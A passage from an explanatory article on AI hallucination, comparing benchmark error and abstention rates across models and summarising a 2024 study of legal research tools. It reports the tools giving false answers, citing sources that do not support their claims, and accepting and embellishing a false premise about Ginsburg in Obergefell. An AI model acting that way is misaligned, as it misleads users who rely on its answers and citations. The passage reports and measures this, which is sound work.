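| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5 but also fewer wrong ones, because it abstained more often. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts three, Sonnet scores 45.8 per hundred questions and GPT-5 scores 38.1. Gemini 3 Pro still scores higher than both, at 48.4.

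The questions are deliberately difficult, so people asking ordinary ones should see fewer errors than this. The test measures only whether answers are correct, so a high score doesn't show that the pages a model cites support its claims.

### Legal research tools

People who pay for a grounded system to avoid errors also encounter them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools with about 200 questions. All three used retrieval, searching collections of legal documents before answering.

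The researchers judged the answers themselves, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source for something the source did not support. By this standard, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about a third. GPT-4 without retrieval did so in 43%.

Some of the questions deliberately contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case in which the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationally. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the premise and added further false information about the case. A lawyer who already knew the case would have noticed the error. For anyone else, the safest course was to read the decision, which uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.
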